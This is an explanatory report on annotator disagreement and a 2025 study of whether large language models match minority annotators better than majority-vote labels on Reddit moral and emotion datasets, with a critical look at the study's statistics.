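# Do large language models agree more with minority annotators than with the majority?

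## Annotators, majority labels and two kinds of minority

In data annotation, people called annotators label raw material, such as texts or images, so that a computer program can learn from it or researchers can test the program on it. Almost everyone will label a photograph of a strawberry as a strawberry, but careful annotators often disagree about whether a comment is offensive, what its writer felt, or which moral concern it expresses. Researchers call tasks of this second kind subjective. Most datasets still give each text only one label, usually decided by a vote.

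Large language models now perform the same labeling tasks as human annotators, and researchers usually score them against the majority label. *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* (Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues, 2024; published in 2025) also scored them against individual annotators. It found that a model can agree more with annotators who depart from the majority than with those who resemble it, and can gain more from the dissenting annotators' examples.

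### From several labels to one

The labels in that study came from two collections of Reddit comments. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) describes the first, for which at least three trained annotators read each of 16,123 comments and marked the moral concerns they found. The main labels were care (avoiding harm to others), equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity (avoiding bodily or spiritual contamination). A comment could have several labels or none. A label counted as the majority's if at least half of the comment's annotators chose it.

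For *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) had 82 annotators label about 58,000 comments with 27 emotions or "neutral". Three people read each comment, and two more joined if the first three had no emotion in common. To train their own model, the researchers dropped every emotion label that only one annotator had chosen for a comment. When five people annotated a comment, a label could be kept with only two votes, so calling the result a "majority" label is imprecise. The neutral term is aggregate label, which means the single label, or set of labels, made from several annotators' choices. Majority voting is still the most common way to make one, according to Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Majority Voting*.

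### Why annotators disagree

Trained annotators still disagree. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) examines a Twitter corpus that 23 trained annotators labelled for moral content. It reports low to moderate agreement, with the lowest on authority, loyalty and purity. For GoEmotions, Belay and colleagues cite a Cohen's kappa of 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

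Some of this is error, as when an annotator is tired or misreads an instruction and would withdraw the label on a second look. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who does not consider "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard" offensive but once labels it offensive by mistake.

Some disagreement comes from ambiguity in the text. "Oh, that's just perfect" may be praise or sarcasm, and without the rest of the conversation an annotator may not give the same answer twice. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives a more serious example, in which whether a post is hate speech depends on who wrote it, because it contains a slur that the targeted group has reclaimed. The annotators of both Reddit collections lacked this kind of context. Demszky and colleagues didn't show theirs the author or the forum, and Trager and colleagues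 had theirs judge comments without reading the post under discussion. Vague instructions can look similar in the data, but Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, treat them separately because they need a different remedy. A better manual can settle whether "Berlin" in "Berlin decided" is a place or a government, but it can't supply a missing conversation.

The remaining source of disagreement is a difference in judgement. Two people can understand "You're being ridiculous" in the same way but disagree about whether it is offensive, and each would repeat their answer if asked again next week.

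Researchers have to ask an annotator the same question twice to tell a slip from a settled judgement. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of only 56 papers that report doing so, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research. Chew and colleagues used one of the rare datasets that allow it, in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and reviewed the pooled answers two months later. When the researchers counted every departure from the consensus as an error, errors varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 in their statistical model). When they counted only labels that annotators themselves later rejected, nearly all the variation was between annotators (1.19, against 0.05 for items). The main source of variation therefore depended on whether the consensus or the annotators themselves defined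 an error, although four annotators are too few to estimate these figures precisely.

Error seems to account for the smaller share of disagreement between annotators on tasks that require judgement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared answers from AI systems. Over 30% of the items contained disagreement, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work in which subjectivity was the main source of disagreement about offensive language. Majority voting is a good remedy for slips, because they tend to fall on different people at different times, but that reasoning does not justify outvoting annotators who meant the label they gave.

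Majority voting can also make labels inconsistent with one another. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) imagine two sentences that contain the same phrase but go to different groups of annotators. If most of one group find the phrase offensive and most of the other do not, only one sentence is labelled hate speech, even though each annotator may have been consistent. Chochlakis and colleagues describe a political version, in which chance sends some comments to mostly Democratic panels and others to mostly Republican ones. The aggregated labels then switch between two outlooks in a way that can't be predicted from the text.

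### One comment, three annotators

A majority vote can also go wrong on a single comment. Trager and colleagues give the ambiguous example "Everything that is going on with abortion these days is reprehensible." They point out that a writer concerned with civil rights might mean that equality is being violated, while a conservative Christian might be expressing a concern for purity. Suppose three hypothetical annotators read it as follows.

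| | Reading of the comment | Labels | Jaccard score with the aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | Women are losing rights and coming to harm | care, equality | 1/2 |
| Annotator B | Abortion harms the unborn and is a sin | care, purity | 1/2 |
| Annotator C | Politicians are defying the courts and betraying voters | authority, loyalty | 0 |
| Aggregate | | care | 1 |
| Imagined model | | care, authority, loyalty | 1/3 |

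Care is the only label with two votes, so the aggregate is care alone, even though no annotator chose care by itself. The two annotators who included care had opposite victims in mind.

The Jaccard score measures how far two sets of labels overlap. It is the number of labels they share, divided by the number of different labels that occur in either:

J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

Annotator A and the aggregate share one label out of two, which gives 1/2. Annotator C shares no labels with the aggregate and scores 0. The imagined model shares one label out of three with the aggregate (1/3) and two out of three with annotator C (2/3). Its score with C is twice its score with the aggregate, even though it found the aggregate's only label.

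F1, the other common score, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's labels that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's labels that the model found). Here F1 is 1/2 against the aggregate and 4/5 against annotator C. Over a whole dataset, micro F1 pools all the label decisions before computing the score, while macro F1 computes a score for each label and averages them.

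Jaccard and F1 always rank the candidates in the same order on a single comment, but their rankings can differ over a dataset because many comments carry no moral label. In the moral corpus, the majority found no moral content in 10,220 of the 16,123 comments. A model that always answered "none" would get a score of 1 on each of those comments under averaged Jaccard (by the usual convention that two empty sets match), but its F1 on the moral labels would be zero. An updated version of the paper by Trager and colleagues reports a case where the two metrics give opposite rankings. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B, a small language model, 30 labelled examples and compared its answers with each annotator's. Its Jaccard scores were lowest for three annotators, at 0.52 to 0.55, compared with 0.66 to 0.72 for the aggregate and the other annotators. Its micro F1 scores were highest for the same three,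 at 0.36 to 0.42, compared with 0.28 to 0.31 for the rest.

Real aggregates are seldom as odd as the one in the table. Chochlakis and colleagues note that the aggregate in their prompts usually matched at least one annotator. They attribute most of the problem to the aggregate matching different annotators on different comments.

### Two kinds of minority

In the example, C is the minority annotator, the one whose labels least resemble the aggregate. The term describes only an annotator's position on a panel. If a fourth annotator chooses authority alone, and half the votes are enough to include a label, the aggregate becomes care and authority. A, B and C then all score 1/3, so C no longer scores lower than A and B, even though C's labels have not changed.

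A demographic minority, by contrast, is a social group that is smaller or less powerful than others in the population. Its members may or may not be minority annotators, but the two overlap often enough to be confused. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) reports that when a statement may be offensive to a group, annotators who belong to that group often disagree with the majority of annotators. They may know the context better or have lived with the consequences. If a panel has only one such member and that person disagrees with the rest, a majority vote discards the opinion a moderator would most want to hear.

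In other data, holding a minority opinion is not clearly linked to belonging to a demographic minority. *That is Unacceptable* (2025) studied how people judge the "cancelling" of public figures and gave its annotators a questionnaire on moral values. Agreement on what was acceptable was only fair (0.22 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale like kappa), yet the study found no statistically significant relationship between annotators' moral values and their gender, age or role as stakeholders. A null result does not prove that no link exists, but demographics alone would not have identified the dissenters on such a panel.

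The two Reddit panels also need careful interpretation because of who was on them. All the GoEmotions annotators were native English speakers from India, whereas Reddit's users lean towards young men, so the panel's majority may not represent the majority of the people who wrote the comments. Trager and colleagues began with 27 undergraduate research assistants and kept the five who performed best. They judged performance partly by agreement with others, so even a dissenter among the final five had been chosen partly for agreeing. The panel came from families wealthier than the American average and leaned liberal, so a conservative on it might well have been a minority annotator while holding views that are common in the country.

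### What a model brings and what it picks up

Through in-context learning, a language model can take on a labelling task without retraining. The user writes a prompt that contains some labelled examples, known as demonstrations, followed by a new text, and the model continues the pattern. It is hard to tell whether the model has learned from an annotator, however, because it may have agreed with that annotator from the start.

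Chochlakis and colleagues separate the two with a pair of prompts. In the first, they draw comments and sets of labels independently, so the labels next to a comment are unrelated to it. This prompt shows the task, the available labels and which labels tend to occur together, but not how anyone applied them to a text. The model's predictions for new comments after this prompt are the prior. The second prompt contains the same comments with the labels that one annotator, or the aggregate, gave them, and the resulting predictions are the posterior. If the imagined model answered "care" after the first prompt and "care, authority, loyalty" after demonstrations from annotator C, the measured gain would be the rise in its Jaccard score with C from 0 to 2/3.

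If a model matches dissenters better than it matches the aggregate, the cause may lie in the model, the labels or the measure. Training may have left the model with a way of reading moral language that happens to resemble the dissenters'. The labels may contribute because an aggregate built from changing panels is hard for anything to match, while a single consistent person is easier. That would explain a poor score on the aggregate but not, without a further step, a better score on minority annotators than on majority ones. The measure may contribute because an annotator who uses moral labels freely gives a model more chances of a match under F1 and fewer easy matches on empty comments under Jaccard. Such an annotator may also be the one who departs from the majority.

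The answer matters in practice because models increasingly do the annotating. All ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had faced the choice between human experts, paid crowdworkers and AI systems as annotators. Two of them said that AI made fewer errors than people but that its errors were harder to explain. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes random disagreement, caused for example by momentary inattention, from systematic disagreement, caused by stable biases. A model's lean would be systematic. The people on a panel lean in different directions, which partly offset one another, while a single model that labels a whole dataset applies the same lean to every item. Developers also use models to judge other models' answers, where the lean can determine which answers count as good.

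## The 2025 study of moral and emotion labels

Chochlakis and colleagues wanted to know why language models seem to learn very little from demonstrations when the task is to recognise moral concerns or emotions. They suspected that the problem lay more in the labels than in the models, so they compared the aggregated labels with those of individual annotators. The result about minority annotators came from this comparison, which also showed which annotators the models matched best.

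### Models that seem to ignore their examples

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models on up to 26 datasets, from hate speech detection to question answering, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt. When random labels replaced the correct ones, scores in nearly all the models fell by no more than 5 percentage points. Scores fell more when random sentences replaced the demonstration texts, by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. They fell by 5 to 16 points when random English words replaced the labels and the model predicted a label from the text in the usual way. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show a model what texts, labels and format to expect, and that the model then does the task with what it already knows.

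Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disputed this. They measured the probability that a model gave to the correct label, as well as whether its top answer was correct. Random labels nearly always lowered that probability, provided the model could do the task at all. They also asked models to tell apart private messages written by two of the researchers, a task that no model could have seen in training, and the models learned it from the demonstrations. But when the labels in the prompt contradicted what a model tended to answer without any examples, performance stopped improving before the model had fully adopted the new labels.

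That limit seems to apply to emotion labels. *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues, 2024) gave models correctly labelled comments from GoEmotions and correctly labelled tweets from a second dataset. The models' predictions were usually closer to their own priors than to the human labels, and the effect grew with model size. All the models also did clearly worse than Demux, a much smaller model built on BERT, a language model from 2018. Demux learns a dataset by adjusting its parameters on the training examples, and its scores on GoEmotions were more than 50% higher.

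One test in that paper suggests that the models' difficulty did not come from the task's format. The researchers took a model's predictions from a prompt with randomly labelled demonstrations, put them into a new prompt as if they were the correct labels, and scored the model against them. GPT-3.5 scored almost twice as high as it did with the human labels, so it could handle seven or eleven overlapping emotions when the labels matched what it would have answered anyway.

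Written reasoning did not solve the problem either. In *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, Chochlakis, Maruthu Pandiyan and colleagues (2024) had experts write a chain of thought for each demonstration. On emotions, the smallest model improved greatly but the most capable ones hardly changed. On the moral corpus, the reasoning did not help. The problem would be hard to spot by reading a model's output. The experts judged 99% of GPT-4o mini's reasoning about the moral comments to be reasonable, and they still judged 81% reasonable when the prompt had paired comments with unrelated reasoning and labels.

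### The hypothesis of inconsistent labels

Both of these papers used aggregate labels, so Chochlakis and colleagues asked whether aggregation itself caused the problem. They hypothesized that aggregation makes labels so inconsistent that a model treats the pairing of texts and labels as noise and relies on its prior instead.

Invented numbers for the study's toy example of Democratic and Republican panels show how this can affect a model's score. Suppose that half of the annotators support each party and that three people drawn at random label each comment. On some topic, every Democrat chooses equality and every Republican chooses authority. The aggregate label will then be equality for about half of the comments on that topic and authority for the rest. A model that had learned the Democrats' judgement perfectly would match every Democrat on every comment, but it would match the aggregate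 label on only about half of them, no more than a model that chose between the two labels at random.

Party explains everything in this dataset, but nobody could recover it from the aggregate labels alone. The problem is worse if the panels that labelled the demonstrations lean towards one party and those that labelled the test comments lean towards the other. The model may then learn a real pattern from its prompt and score lower for applying it.

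If this is what goes wrong, the same model should do better with the labels of a single person.

### The same comments with different labels

To test the hypothesis, the researchers needed comments that several people had labelled, so that they could change the labels in a prompt without changing anything else. In the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus they used five annotators, numbered 00 to 04. Annotators 00, 01 and 03 had enough comments in common to form one group, and 02 and 04 formed another. Groups were harder to find in GoEmotions because its 82 annotators seldom labelled the same comments. The researchers found two usable groups of three people and none larger. Three of the four groups had 100 test comments and the fourth had 71.

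For GoEmotions, they also merged the 27 emotions into seven: admiration, anger, fear, joy, optimism, sadness and surprise. They took the grouping from Demszky and colleagues, who had found that annotators tend to label the same comments with related emotions, such as annoyance and anger or nervousness and fear.

A prompt for the moral corpus began with an instruction to choose none, one or several of the six moral labels. It then gave 45 comments as demonstrations, each followed by its labels, and ended with the comment that the model had to label. One demonstration, a comment asking whether anyone watched the British politician Nigel Farage rebuke the EU, had the label "none". Within a group, the demonstrations and their order stayed the same for every annotator, for the aggregate and for the prior. This matters because the choice and order of demonstrations alone can change a model's answers.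 The researchers wrote the prompts as plain text because the models did worse in the usual chat format, where they added unrequested explanations and sometimes answered with emojis instead of emotion words.

The six models were Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters (7B and 70B), Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. All date from 2023 or 2024 and are far weaker than today's leading models. To save computing power, the researchers ran the Llama models in a compressed form that stores each parameter in four bits. They ran every setting three times, with different demonstrations each time.

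### How unrelated labels reveal the prior

An ordinary demonstration is a comment *x* together with the labels *y* that the annotator gave it. In the notation of the study, such pairs come from the joint distribution p(x, y). For the prior, the researchers drew the two parts separately:

p_I(x, y) = p(x) p(y)

Suppose an annotator gave "care, equality" to a quarter of the comments, "authority" to another quarter and nothing to the rest. A prompt made in this way will still show that about half of the comments have no label and that care and equality occur together, because each set of labels stays whole. But under the formula, the probability of a set of labels is the same for every comment: p(y | x) = p(y). If the model then labels a new comment about a neglected child "care" and one about a football score "none", that distinction must come from its training.

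In their earlier work on emotion, Chochlakis and colleagues also tried to find the prior by leaving out the demonstrations, which is simpler, and by using a coin toss to decide the label for each emotion. Both methods gave predictions that were further from the human labels and from the model's other predictions. In the same experiments, predictions made after unrelated labels changed from one run to the next about as much as ordinary predictions did, so the "prior" is an estimate from a few prompts and not a fixed property of a model.

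In the chain-of-thought experiments, the researchers used 15 demonstrations instead of 45 because the reasoning made the prompts longer. The reasoning for the Farage comment, for example, is that the commenter expresses interest in what he did but no moral sentiment about it. Two trained research assistants, not the annotators, wrote the reasoning, separately for each annotator's labels and for the aggregate, after the researchers had found that models' own explanations were shallow and missed the more complex cases. The researchers obtained a prior for these experiments by drawing the comment, the labels and the reasoning independently of one another.

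The researchers scored the moral predictions with micro F1 and the emotion predictions with the Jaccard score. On the moral corpus, Jaccard scores were very high but F1 scores were very low. They took this as a sign of nearly random performance on a dataset where most comments have no moral label.

### Which annotators the models matched

The first comparison used only the models' priors. For each of the six models on each of the two datasets, Chochlakis and colleagues correlated annotators' similarity to the aggregate with their similarity to the model's prior. If the priors resembled the majority's judgement, most of the 12 correlations should have been positive. Seven were negative and four were positive. Two of the negative correlations and one of the positive ones were statistically significant, which means that chance alone would seldom produce a correlation that strong. The priors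 therefore tended to be closer to annotators who were unlike the aggregate, but the tendency was weak, and each correlation was based on only five or six people.

The researchers then compared the priors with the results after the real demonstrations, treating the aggregate as one more annotator. Annotators who resembled a model's prior also tended to score well in the posterior. All 12 correlations were positive, and 11 were significant. For measured gain, the only significant correlations were negative. Annotators further from the model at the start tended to gain more from their own demonstrations, although a low starting score also leaves more room to rise.

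By that pattern, the aggregate should have gained a lot, because it often started low. For each model, the researchers ranked the aggregate against the individual annotators and reported its average percentile. The last two columns of the table below show averages of the ranks the researchers listed, where first is best.

| | Average percentile of the aggregate | Average place among 6, moral labels | Average place among 7, emotion labels |
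|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the prior | 33rd | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Posterior performance | 22nd | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Measured gain | 39th | 4.0 | 3.8 |

A contender in the middle of the ranking would have an average rank of 3.5 on the moral labels and 4 on the emotion labels. Because of how the percentiles are calculated, that would put it near the 42nd percentile, not the 50th. The aggregate's posterior performance was clearly poor, especially on the moral labels, where it ranked last for three of the six models. Its similarity to the prior was low on the moral labels and exactly in the middle on the emotion labels. Its measured gain was close to typical on both datasets. The researchers argue that a typical gain is still disappointing for a contender that started behind, and they take it as a sign that the aggregate's labels add noise to the prompt.

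The finding about minority annotators comes from a third set of correlations, which used the aggregate only as a reference point. For each model and dataset, the researchers correlated an annotator's similarity to the aggregate with the model's posterior performance for that annotator, and then with the measured gain. Of these 24 correlations, 17 were negative, and six of those were significant. Only one positive correlation was significant. Annotators who were less like the aggregate tended to end up closer to the model and to gain more from their own demonstrations. Chochlakis and colleagues call the second effect amplification.

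The researchers suggest that the models may combine evidence during training in a more suitable way than a simple majority vote does, so the fault would lie with the majority label rather than the models. This is a conjecture, because the experiment shows which annotators a model resembles but does not test how the resemblance came about.

In a small side test, the researchers ran Llama 3 8B on part of the moral corpus with four and with eight bits per parameter, to check that compressing the Llama models had not produced the results. With four bits, its micro F1 score was 0.08 against the aggregate and 0.09, 0.24 and 0.12 against three annotators. With eight bits, it was 0.12 against the aggregate and 0.12, 0.21 and 0.13 against the annotators. In both versions, the advantage of individuals over the aggregate came mostly from one annotator, while the other two were about level with the aggregate.

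The researchers also compared the aggregate with the annotator whom the models had matched best. That annotator's labels gave large improvements on two of the three metrics for every model except Llama 2 70B. The researchers rightly call this a best-case scenario, because they chose the annotator after seeing the scores. A suitable individual can improve the results this much, but another might have done no better than the aggregate.

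### The results with written reasoning

Some of the results held with chain of thought. Contenders who resembled the prior again tended to have higher posterior scores (10 of 12 correlations were positive, six of them significant) and to gain less (10 of 12 were negative, four of them significant). The aggregate was still among the worst performers on the moral labels, but it had no clear rank on the emotion labels.

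The advantage of minority annotators did not carry over to the experiments with reasoning. When the researchers correlated similarity to the aggregate with performance and with gain, some correlations were negative and others positive. They note that they had fewer runs in this setting, and say only that the results do not seem to contradict the earlier ones. That is fair, but it means the main finding rests on the experiments without reasoning. The two settings also differed in other ways. With reasoning, the models saw a third as many demonstrations, and the same two assistants wrote the explanations for every annotator, which may have reduced some of the differences between annotators.

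### Annotator 01 and the authority label

Writing the explanations revealed that annotator 01 often chose authority when a comment mentioned even one authority figure, while the other annotators did not. Because this habit was unusually clear, consistent and visible in the text, the researchers could use it to test directly whether models learn from demonstrations. If they do, their F1 score for annotator 01's authority labels should rise between the prior and the posterior. In the chain-of-thought prompts, the researchers stated the habit explicitly in the written reasoning. For comparison, they randomly picked another label, equality.

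| Model | Authority, labels only | Authority, with reasoning | Equality, labels only | Equality, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 → 0.22 | 0.16 → 0.33 | 0.20 → 0.13 | 0.52 → 0.20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.12 → 0.28 | 0.08 → 0.28 | 0.04 → 0.07 | 0.30 → 0.48 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.04 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.26 | 0.08 → 0.13 | 0.04 → 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.26 → 0.35 | 0.24 → 0.38 | 0.13 → 0.27 | 0.24 → 0.38 |
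| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.32 → 0.36 | 0.25 → 0.36 | 0.17 → 0.47 | 0.26 → 0.35 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 → 0.40 | 0.30 → 0.29 | 0.39 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.22 |

Each cell gives the prior's F1 score, then the posterior's. The authority score rose in 11 of the 12 settings, and the one drop was tiny. The equality score rose in nine and fell in three, once from 0.52 to 0.20. Chochlakis and colleagues conclude that models can revise their priors to some extent when the labels, or the reasons given for them, are clear and consistent.

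The authority label gained 0.11 on average and the equality label 0.05, but the whole difference comes from Llama 2 7B, the smallest model. Across the other five models, both labels gained about 0.11, though authority's score rose more steadily than equality's. The scores also varied a lot between runs. For authority, the ranges of the prior and posterior scores are clearly separate in only three of the 12 settings.

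The researchers give another possible explanation, that annotator 01 used the authority label more often. If someone marks authority on a quarter of all comments, a model that put authority on every comment would find all of that person's authority labels and be right a quarter of the time, for an F1 score of 0.40. That equals the best authority score in the table, yet the model would have learned nothing about what the annotator was responding to. The use of a prior partly addresses this concern because the study takes the unrelated labels from the same annotator, so both prompts contain about equally many authority labels. A model could still use a label more often after seeing it next to fitting comments, without having learned the annotator's particular rule.

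Annotator 01 may also help explain the main result. In the later comparison by Trager and colleagues, Llama 3 8B had low Jaccard and high F1 scores for three annotators, including one numbered 1, who is presumably the same person. This pattern would be expected for someone who differs from the aggregate by using labels freely.

### How much aggregation explains

Chochlakis and colleagues conclude that aggregation introduces inconsistencies that lead models to disregard the demonstrations, so the posterior for the aggregate collapses to the prior. They are more tentative about minority annotators, saying that these annotators may both align better with the models and see their perspectives amplified. They describe all this evidence as correlational.

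They also state that aggregation does not explain everything. Demux outperformed all six models on the aggregate labels by a wide margin, whether or not the models used chain of thought. Demux was trained on aggregate labels, so those labels must contain a pattern that a model can learn. The updated paper by Trager and colleagues shows the same gap with other models. A BERT model trained on the majority's moral labels reached an F1 score of 0.62 for care and 0.51 for purity, while the best results from prompts with five demonstrations were 0.44 and 0.21.

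This does not refute the hypothesis. Inconsistent labels could still hurt in-context learning more than ordinary training, because a model that sees only 45 comments cannot average out chance differences in who sat on each panel the way a model trained on thousands can. But a large gap remained after the switch to individual annotators, which removes the panels altogether. Chochlakis and colleagues mention the complexity of the task as another likely cause. They add that datasets with stricter instructions might not show the same behaviour, because such instructions push annotators towards agreement.

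Later work by overlapping groups of researchers generally supports these findings, though not uniformly. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a different method and found that models reject aggregate labels more often than individuals' labels. Trager and colleagues, including Chochlakis, used newer models to repeat the comparison of annotators on the moral corpus. They report that demonstrations from a particular annotator brought modest gains, mainly for annotators who diverged more from the majority. This fits the 2025 finding about amplification.

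Trager and colleagues' results for the aggregate are less clear. They report that models again tended to get lower F1 scores against the aggregate than against individual annotators, but some models did not. With 30 demonstrations, Qwen3 30B had a micro F1 score of 0.36 against the aggregate and between 0.31 and 0.37 against the six annotators. GPT-OSS 20B, which received definitions of the moral labels instead of demonstrations, scored 0.40 against the aggregate and did better against only one annotator. Whether an annotator's own demonstrations worked better than general definitions depended on the metric, and they call this comparison inconclusive.

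Chochlakis and colleagues recommend that researchers publish every annotator's labels and model individuals instead of the aggregate. One of their reasons is practical, since using chain of thought requires someone to write down why a comment deserves its labels. An annotator's labels at least reflect one person's judgement, even if an assistant has to reconstruct it. When the vote produces a combination that no annotator chose, there may be no one whose reasoning the explanation could describe.

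## How much the 2025 correlations can show

In the abstract of their 2025 study, Chochlakis and colleagues write that it is "possible" for minority annotators to align better with language models and to have their perspectives amplified. In the introduction, they make the stronger claim that models "favor minority annotators more than majority annotators". The correlations support the claim in the abstract much better than the one in the introduction.

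The researchers caution that they used only two datasets, with 71 or 100 test comments for each group of annotators, and that they compressed the Llama models. They also note that they did not correct for the number of tests they ran or intervene on anything that might cause a model to match one annotator better than another.

### Counting the negative correlations

A sign test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. It ignores the strength of each correlation and assumes that positive and negative correlations are equally likely. The study does not include this test, so the p-values here were calculated for this report from the study's published counts.

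For the models' priors, seven correlations between similarity to the aggregate and similarity to the model were negative and four were positive. The study counts the twelfth as neither. Eleven tosses of a fair coin give a split at least this uneven, in either direction, more than half the time:

p = 2 × [C(11,7) + C(11,8) + C(11,9) + C(11,10) + C(11,11)] / 2¹¹ = 2 × 562 / 2048 ≈ 0.55

These counts therefore give almost no support to the idea that models start out closer to minority annotators.

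The result for performance and gain after real demonstrations is stronger, as 17 of the 24 correlations are negative. If the other seven are all positive, p is about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. If one of the seven is exactly zero and is left out of the count, p is about 0.03.

### Eleven people counted many times

Even these figures overstate the evidence, because a sign test assumes that the correlations are independent. The 24 correlations come from six models, two datasets and two measures, but only 11 annotators. An annotator's similarity to the aggregate depends only on human labels, so it is the same for every model. If one unusual annotator is easy for the models to match, all six models' correlations for that dataset can shift in the same direction.

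Newer work suggests that the choice of annotator affects different models' scores in similar ways. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents know when to ask before acting, scored ten models against each of three annotators. The scores varied widely between annotators, but the same three models scored highest against all three. Models can also give very similar answers. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) found that three leading models agreed with each other on 91% of moral judgements, while human annotators agreed on 88%. But this varies by task, and in *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), seven models agreed with each other much less than two human coders did.

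If the six models in the 2025 study had behaved identically, there would be only two independent results, one for each dataset. Two such results would point in the same direction half the time by chance. The actual evidence is equivalent to somewhere between two and 24 independent results.

The significance tests have a similar problem, because the researchers counted the three runs of each experiment as separate data points, turning five annotators into 15 points. With 15 independent points, a correlation of about 0.51 is significant, but with five it has to reach 0.88. If the three runs had given identical scores, about nine in 24 tests would have come out significant by chance. The study found seven significant correlations, six of them negative. The runs used different demonstrations and their scores did differ, so the true rate of false alarms is lower than that, but it is probably well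 above the intended one in 20.

In a test that treats each annotator as one unit, no correlation on the moral labels could have passed the usual Bonferroni correction for multiple tests, however strong it was. The correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 24, or about 0.002. There are only 120 ways to shuffle five annotators, so the test can't produce a p-value below 1/120, or about 0.008.

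Each correlation also combines two groups of annotators whose test comments differed. If one group's comments had more obvious moral content, everyone in that group might score higher for reasons unrelated to dissent. Comparing annotators within each group would remove this problem but leave only two or three people per comparison.

Some statistical methods account for repeated measurements. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) studied 54 combinations of models and datasets and adjusted their error estimates because results from the same model tend to be alike. A similar adjustment for annotators would need many more than 11 people.

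### Low starting scores and high gains

Regression to the mean also complicates the correlations, because a prior score that is too low by chance makes the measured gain too high. Suppose three annotators all have a true prior score of 0.30 and a true posterior score of 0.35. If noise makes their measured priors 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, their measured gains are 0.10, 0.05 and 0. The correlation between prior and gain is then perfectly negative, even though the demonstrations helped equally in all three cases.

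Noise of about this size is realistic. In the study's side test with Llama 3 8B, the micro F1 score for a single annotator varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04 at four bits and up to 0.06 at eight bits.

The problem does not depend on noise alone. If P is the prior score, Q the posterior score and G = Q − P the gain, then

Cov(G, P) = Cov(Q, P) − Var(P)

The correlation between prior and gain is negative whenever the posterior rises by less than one point, on average, for each extra point of prior. Chochlakis and colleagues inferred from their negative correlations that models tend to give a larger boost to opinions they disagree with, but this arithmetic would produce much the same pattern without any such tendency.

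However, regression to the mean does not explain the finding about minority annotators. Annotators who resembled the aggregate tended, if anything, to have lower priors, so regression to the mean would give them larger gains and make the correlation between similarity to the aggregate and gain positive. The study found mostly negative correlations, so regression to the mean probably hid part of the effect. The exceptions are the four cases in which annotators close to the aggregate had higher priors, where regression to the mean would have favoured the minority annotators.

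### Annotators who use many labels

A more serious alternative is that the models and the minority annotators both use labels freely. If an annotator marks a label on a share *a* of comments, and a model marks it on a share *m* without any regard to that annotator's choices, they will coincide on a share *am*. The expected F1 score is then roughly

F1 = 2am / (a + m)

For a model that marks a label on 30% of comments, chance alone gives these scores:

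| Share of comments the annotator labels | F1 | Average Jaccard score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| 25% | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.34 | 0.54 |

The F1 score nearly quadruples from the first row to the last, although the model and the annotator share only a tendency to use the label. The Jaccard score falls, so the last row has the same combination of high F1 and low Jaccard scores that Trager and colleagues found for three annotators.

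Annotators who use many labels are likely to be minority annotators. A majority vote removes labels that only one person chose, so each such label moves that person further from the aggregate. Annotators can differ in how many labels they use even when they follow the same instructions. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, two coders looked for signs of synchronized behaviour in descriptions of rituals. Their labelling rates differed significantly for five of six features, and one coder generally found more instances than the other. A low threshold for calling something moral is also a judgement, but sharing that threshold is a much weaker form of agreement than sharing a moral outlook.

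The explanation also requires models to apply many labels, and there is evidence that they do on the moral corpus. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, cite a similar tendency to label texts as offensive or abusive. How many labels a model gives may depend partly on how it writes its answer. Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, found that models write labels one at a time and tend to suppress all but one at each step.

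Label frequency could even produce larger gains for minority annotators. Suppose real demonstrations lead a model to use a label on 30% of comments instead of 20%. By the same formula, its F1 score rises by about 0.05 for an annotator who applies the label to 25% of comments, but by less than 0.01 for one who applies it to 5%. The study's method of measuring the prior should limit this effect but may not remove it.

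Models can pick up an annotator's rating habits. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models ten examples from one annotator at a time. In a task that rated paraphrases from −5 to +5, one annotator used 0 far more often than the others. The models tended to copy this, and they never predicted 0 for two annotators who rarely used it.

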